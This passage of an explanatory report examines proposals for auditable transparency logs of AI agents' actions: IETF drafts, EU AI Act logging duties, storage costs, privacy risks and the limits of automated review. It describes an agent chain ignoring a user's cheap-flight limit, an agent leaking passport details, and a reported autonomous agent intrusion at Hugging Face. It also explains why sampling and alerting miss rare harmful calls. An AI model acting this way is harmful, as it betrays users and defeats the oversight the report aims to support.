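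In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The conversation record would show what the user asked for. The delegation records would show which limits each agent passed on, so an auditor could look for the agent that left out the request for a cheap flight. If the airline's agent received that limit and ignored it, the action record should show that. The user would then know whom to ask for a refund, provided that all three companies had kept the records.

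The architecture can also attach evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, when a record was made. This evidence helps show that the record is authentic, while the transparency log shows that it existed by a certain time.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes AGTP-LOG, a public Merkle log for agents that use a proposed protocol called AGTP. Its five required kinds of entry concern an agent's identity: creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. The travel agent's five tool calls would therefore add nothing to the log, but an airline could still use it to check whether an issuer had revoked the agent's identity.

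The platform that issues an agent's identity also runs the log, and nobody else may submit entries. Hood presents this as a strength because the agent can't forge or omit its own records. But the platform could still forge or omit them, and it may have good reason to protect an agent whose identity it issued. Certificate Transparency guards against this by letting anyone submit certificates and having browsers require promises from more than one log. AGTP-LOG leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

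The AGTP-LOG draft also has a circular step. An agent's ID is the hash of its identity document, which must contain the receipt for its own log entry. But that entry must already contain the document and its ID, so the platform can't complete either the document or the entry first. Certificate Transparency solved a similar problem with precertificates, and AGTP-LOG would need something comparable.

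The receipt drafts overlap heavily. Sahu lists seven related formats, including Sharif's, and acknowledges that neither chaining nor signing such records is new. Sahu's version hashes each line exactly as it appears in the file, while the other chained formats first convert the record to a standard layout or leave out its signature. A program that checks one kind of chain would therefore reject another. Commercial Mac software already uses Sahu's format, and four programs can verify it.

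| Proposal | What it would log | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT | Any signed statement | Published as RFC 9943 |
| Audit architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | Conversations, actions, delegations, permission changes | Individual draft, September 2026 |
| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | Agent identity events | Individual draft; the May 2026 version expired on November 27 |
| Action receipts (Sahu) | Agent actions, in a hash chain | Individual draft, August 2026 |
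| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Agent actions and decisions, in a hash chain | Individual draft, August 2026 |

AUDIT is an effort to turn the architecture into an official project. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group. The request listed six areas of overlapping technology, including OAuth and SCITT. The IETF declined it on July 6, and the request's public history gives no reason.

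The IETF held an AUDIT session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a draft charter. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses the meeting but doesn't report whether it led to a working group. The architecture remains an individual draft.

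### The EU's logging rules

Several drafts cite the EU's AI Act as a reason to hurry. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use such systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Sharif's draft, dated August 19, 2026, incorrectly says that these duties took effect that month. An amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery.

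Article 12 doesn't mention cryptography, although Hood writes that it also requires cryptographically verifiable provenance. Sahu stays closer to the text, observing that the Act doesn't prescribe a record format with protection against tampering. An ordinary log could therefore satisfy Article 12, and a company that adds a hash chain or outside witnesses goes beyond its requirements. An agent that books a holiday probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case, though one that ranks job applicants would.

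### Ten billion entries a day

If 10 million agents each made 1,000 tool calls a day, a log of their actions would gain 10 billion records a day, or about 116,000 a second. Let's Encrypt often issues ten million certificates a day, so all certificate authorities together probably issue tens of millions. The action log would gain hundreds of times as many records each day as there are certificates issued.

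At 500 bytes a record, a log of 10 billion records a day would grow by 5 terabytes a day. A 500-byte record is realistic but tight. In Sahu's format, the public key, signature and previous hash alone take up 256 characters, which leaves less than half of the space for describing the action. Sharif recommends a limit of 64 kilobytes per record and would have software reject records larger than 256 kilobytes. If every record reached 64 kilobytes, the log would grow by 640 terabytes a day.

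Storage is affordable if the records stay small. Six months of 500-byte records take up about 910 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, one copy would cost around $18,000 a month, or less than a fifth of a cent per agent. The hashes in the Merkle tree would add about 64 bytes per record. Each inclusion proof is about 1.1 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the record it supports, so it makes sense to calculate proofs only when someone asks for them.

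Reading the whole log would be harder, because a monitor would have to download 463 megabits per second around the clock. That volume is about 180 times the 28 gigabytes a day that Li, Lin and colleagues considered too much for site owners to follow.

There are several ways to put less into a shared log:

| What goes into the shared log | Entries a day | Data a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every call, at 500 bytes | 10 billion | 5 TB |
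| One call in 100, at 500 bytes | 100 million | 50 GB |
| One top hash a minute from each of 10,000 companies, at 200 bytes | 14.4 million | 2.9 GB |

Publishing only top hashes gives the most protection for the least data. Each company keeps its own records but can't change them later without contradicting a hash that others have seen. This would produce 14.4 million hashes a day, roughly as many entries as the certificate logs already handle. But outsiders can't search the records, and a company could still lose them or refuse to hand them over.

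Sampling works for common problems and fails for rare ones. If a log keeps one call in 100 at random and an agent makes k harmful calls, the chance that the log contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If a log keeps a random 1% of an agent's calls, it has a 1% chance of recording a single bad call and a 63% chance of recording at least one of 100. An agent that sends passport details to a stranger once would almost certainly go undetected. It is better to keep every record and have people review a sample, so the evidence still exists if someone complains.

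Kühlewind and Birkholz would send only consequential records to a transparency log. If one call in 100 were consequential, these records would also total 50 gigabytes a day, and they would include the purchases people are likely to dispute. But it is hard to decide in advance which calls are consequential. A gateway that treats every payment as important and every email as routine would log the ticket purchase but miss the email containing the passport details. Even a search can do harm if the agent includes a secret in the search terms.

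A sensible compromise is to keep everything locally, publish top hashes every minute, and log payments and other hard-to-reverse actions individually before they happen.

### What the records give away

A certificate log reveals server names. Flanagan argues that records of agents' activity can reveal much more, because they may include a person's goals, their constraints and which decisions they were willing to delegate. An airline website might learn from ordinary browsing that someone is looking for flights, but an agent's instructions could also show that the person has a medical condition, has a spending limit and wants to attend a job interview without their employer finding out.

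But an auditor needs some of this information. For example, they can't tell that a business-class ticket was a mistake without knowing that the user asked for a cheap one.

The usual precaution is to log hashes instead of contents. Sahu recommends logging identifiers, counts and digests rather than messages or files. Halo-record hashes the details of each call and keeps a summary, redacted by searching for common patterns in secrets and personal data. That should catch a card number, but a phrase like "needs a seat near the toilet" doesn't match any obvious pattern. Sharif's format uses plain SHA-256 hashes of an action's inputs and outputs. Short or predictable contents would be easy to guess from these hashes, so a salted commitment would be safer.

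Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a log entry reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if hashing perfectly hides its contents. The identifier that lets an auditor match records across services would also let those services combine their data about the user. The identifier can show how large a task was, which agents took part and how they were connected.

They suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only the auditor can read it. A company could also replace the details of its internal agents with a meaningless code before a call leaves its network. These measures make the auditor a more attractive target, since only the auditor could then piece together the full record. Flanagan offers a simpler way to reduce the risk. A service often needs to know that an agent has permission to do something, but not always who gave it.

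How much leaks also depends on who can read the log:

| | Public log | Shared log | Sealed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the entries | Anyone | A fixed group, such as a travel marketplace's members and auditor | The company, and others only when it opens an entry or a court orders it to |
| Who might spot a harmful action early | Anyone with enough context | Members of the group | The company |
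| Main danger | Strangers learn private plans | Members study one another's customers | The company withholds entries |
| A good use | Agents' identities and revocations | Purchases between companies | Emails, health and personal files |

A sealed log would suit most of the travel agent's work, and its top hashes would go to outside witnesses. To keep the company from withholding an entry, the gateway could also send the user an encrypted copy of every record about their trip. As long as the gateway had recorded the call, the user would have a copy of record 5 even if the company later claimed to have lost it.

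### Reading the log

Harmful actions are seldom as easy to recognize as a false certificate is for the domain's owner. Travel agents send passport details to airlines every day, and call 5 differs only in who received them. To protect the user's privacy, the log may contain only a hash of the message and a code for the recipient, but then a reviewer can't tell call 5 from a normal booking.

Several parties could read the logs, and each knows different things. The user knows what they asked for and could check five actions in a minute, but not five thousand. The company's security team can see all of the company's agents but may not know what each user wanted. An airline can judge whether a booking looks fraudulent but can't see the email. Insurers have started to ask about tamper-evident logs, according to Kuan, and may eventually push for outside auditors.

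Kuan describes an autonomous agent that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, the company reported that reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. A person reviewing one action a minute would need about 37 working days to get through them all. At the same speed, reading 10 billion records a day would take almost 21 million full-time reviewers, about two for every agent.

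Software therefore has to do most of the reading. Sahu's four verification programs are evidence that software can detect changes to a record, but they don't establish whether it can recognize a harmful action in an unchanged record. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave that judgment to the auditor. The certificate logs are a discouraging precedent, since Cloudflare's alerts missed the certificates for 1.1.1.1 even though Cloudflare knew it had not requested them.

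A convincing test of automated review would need to measure how many harmful calls the software catches and how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms matter a great deal when harm is rare. If p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of ordinary calls that it flags by mistake, the fraction of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

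Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, one of them harmful, and its monitoring software catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The software would raise about 1,000 alarms a day, and only about one in 1,100 would be real. A security team might well start to ignore them. For half of the alarms to be real, the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million harmless calls.

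Simple rules can do better on some calls. Software can easily flag a second ticket, a price over 400 euros or an email to an address the user has never contacted. But a gateway could apply the same rules beforehand and block the call, which would be more useful than finding it in a log afterwards.

Logs are more valuable for finding patterns that no single call reveals. An email containing passport details may look routine, but not when 300 agents send such emails to the same address in one afternoon. To detect this, software must be able to match the address across records. Commitments with a different random salt for every record would hide the match. A keyed hash would preserve it, because the same address always gives the same result, and would prevent anyone without the key from testing guesses. But anyone who can read such a log can follow one person's contacts from record to record,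 even without knowing their names, so only a small group should have access.
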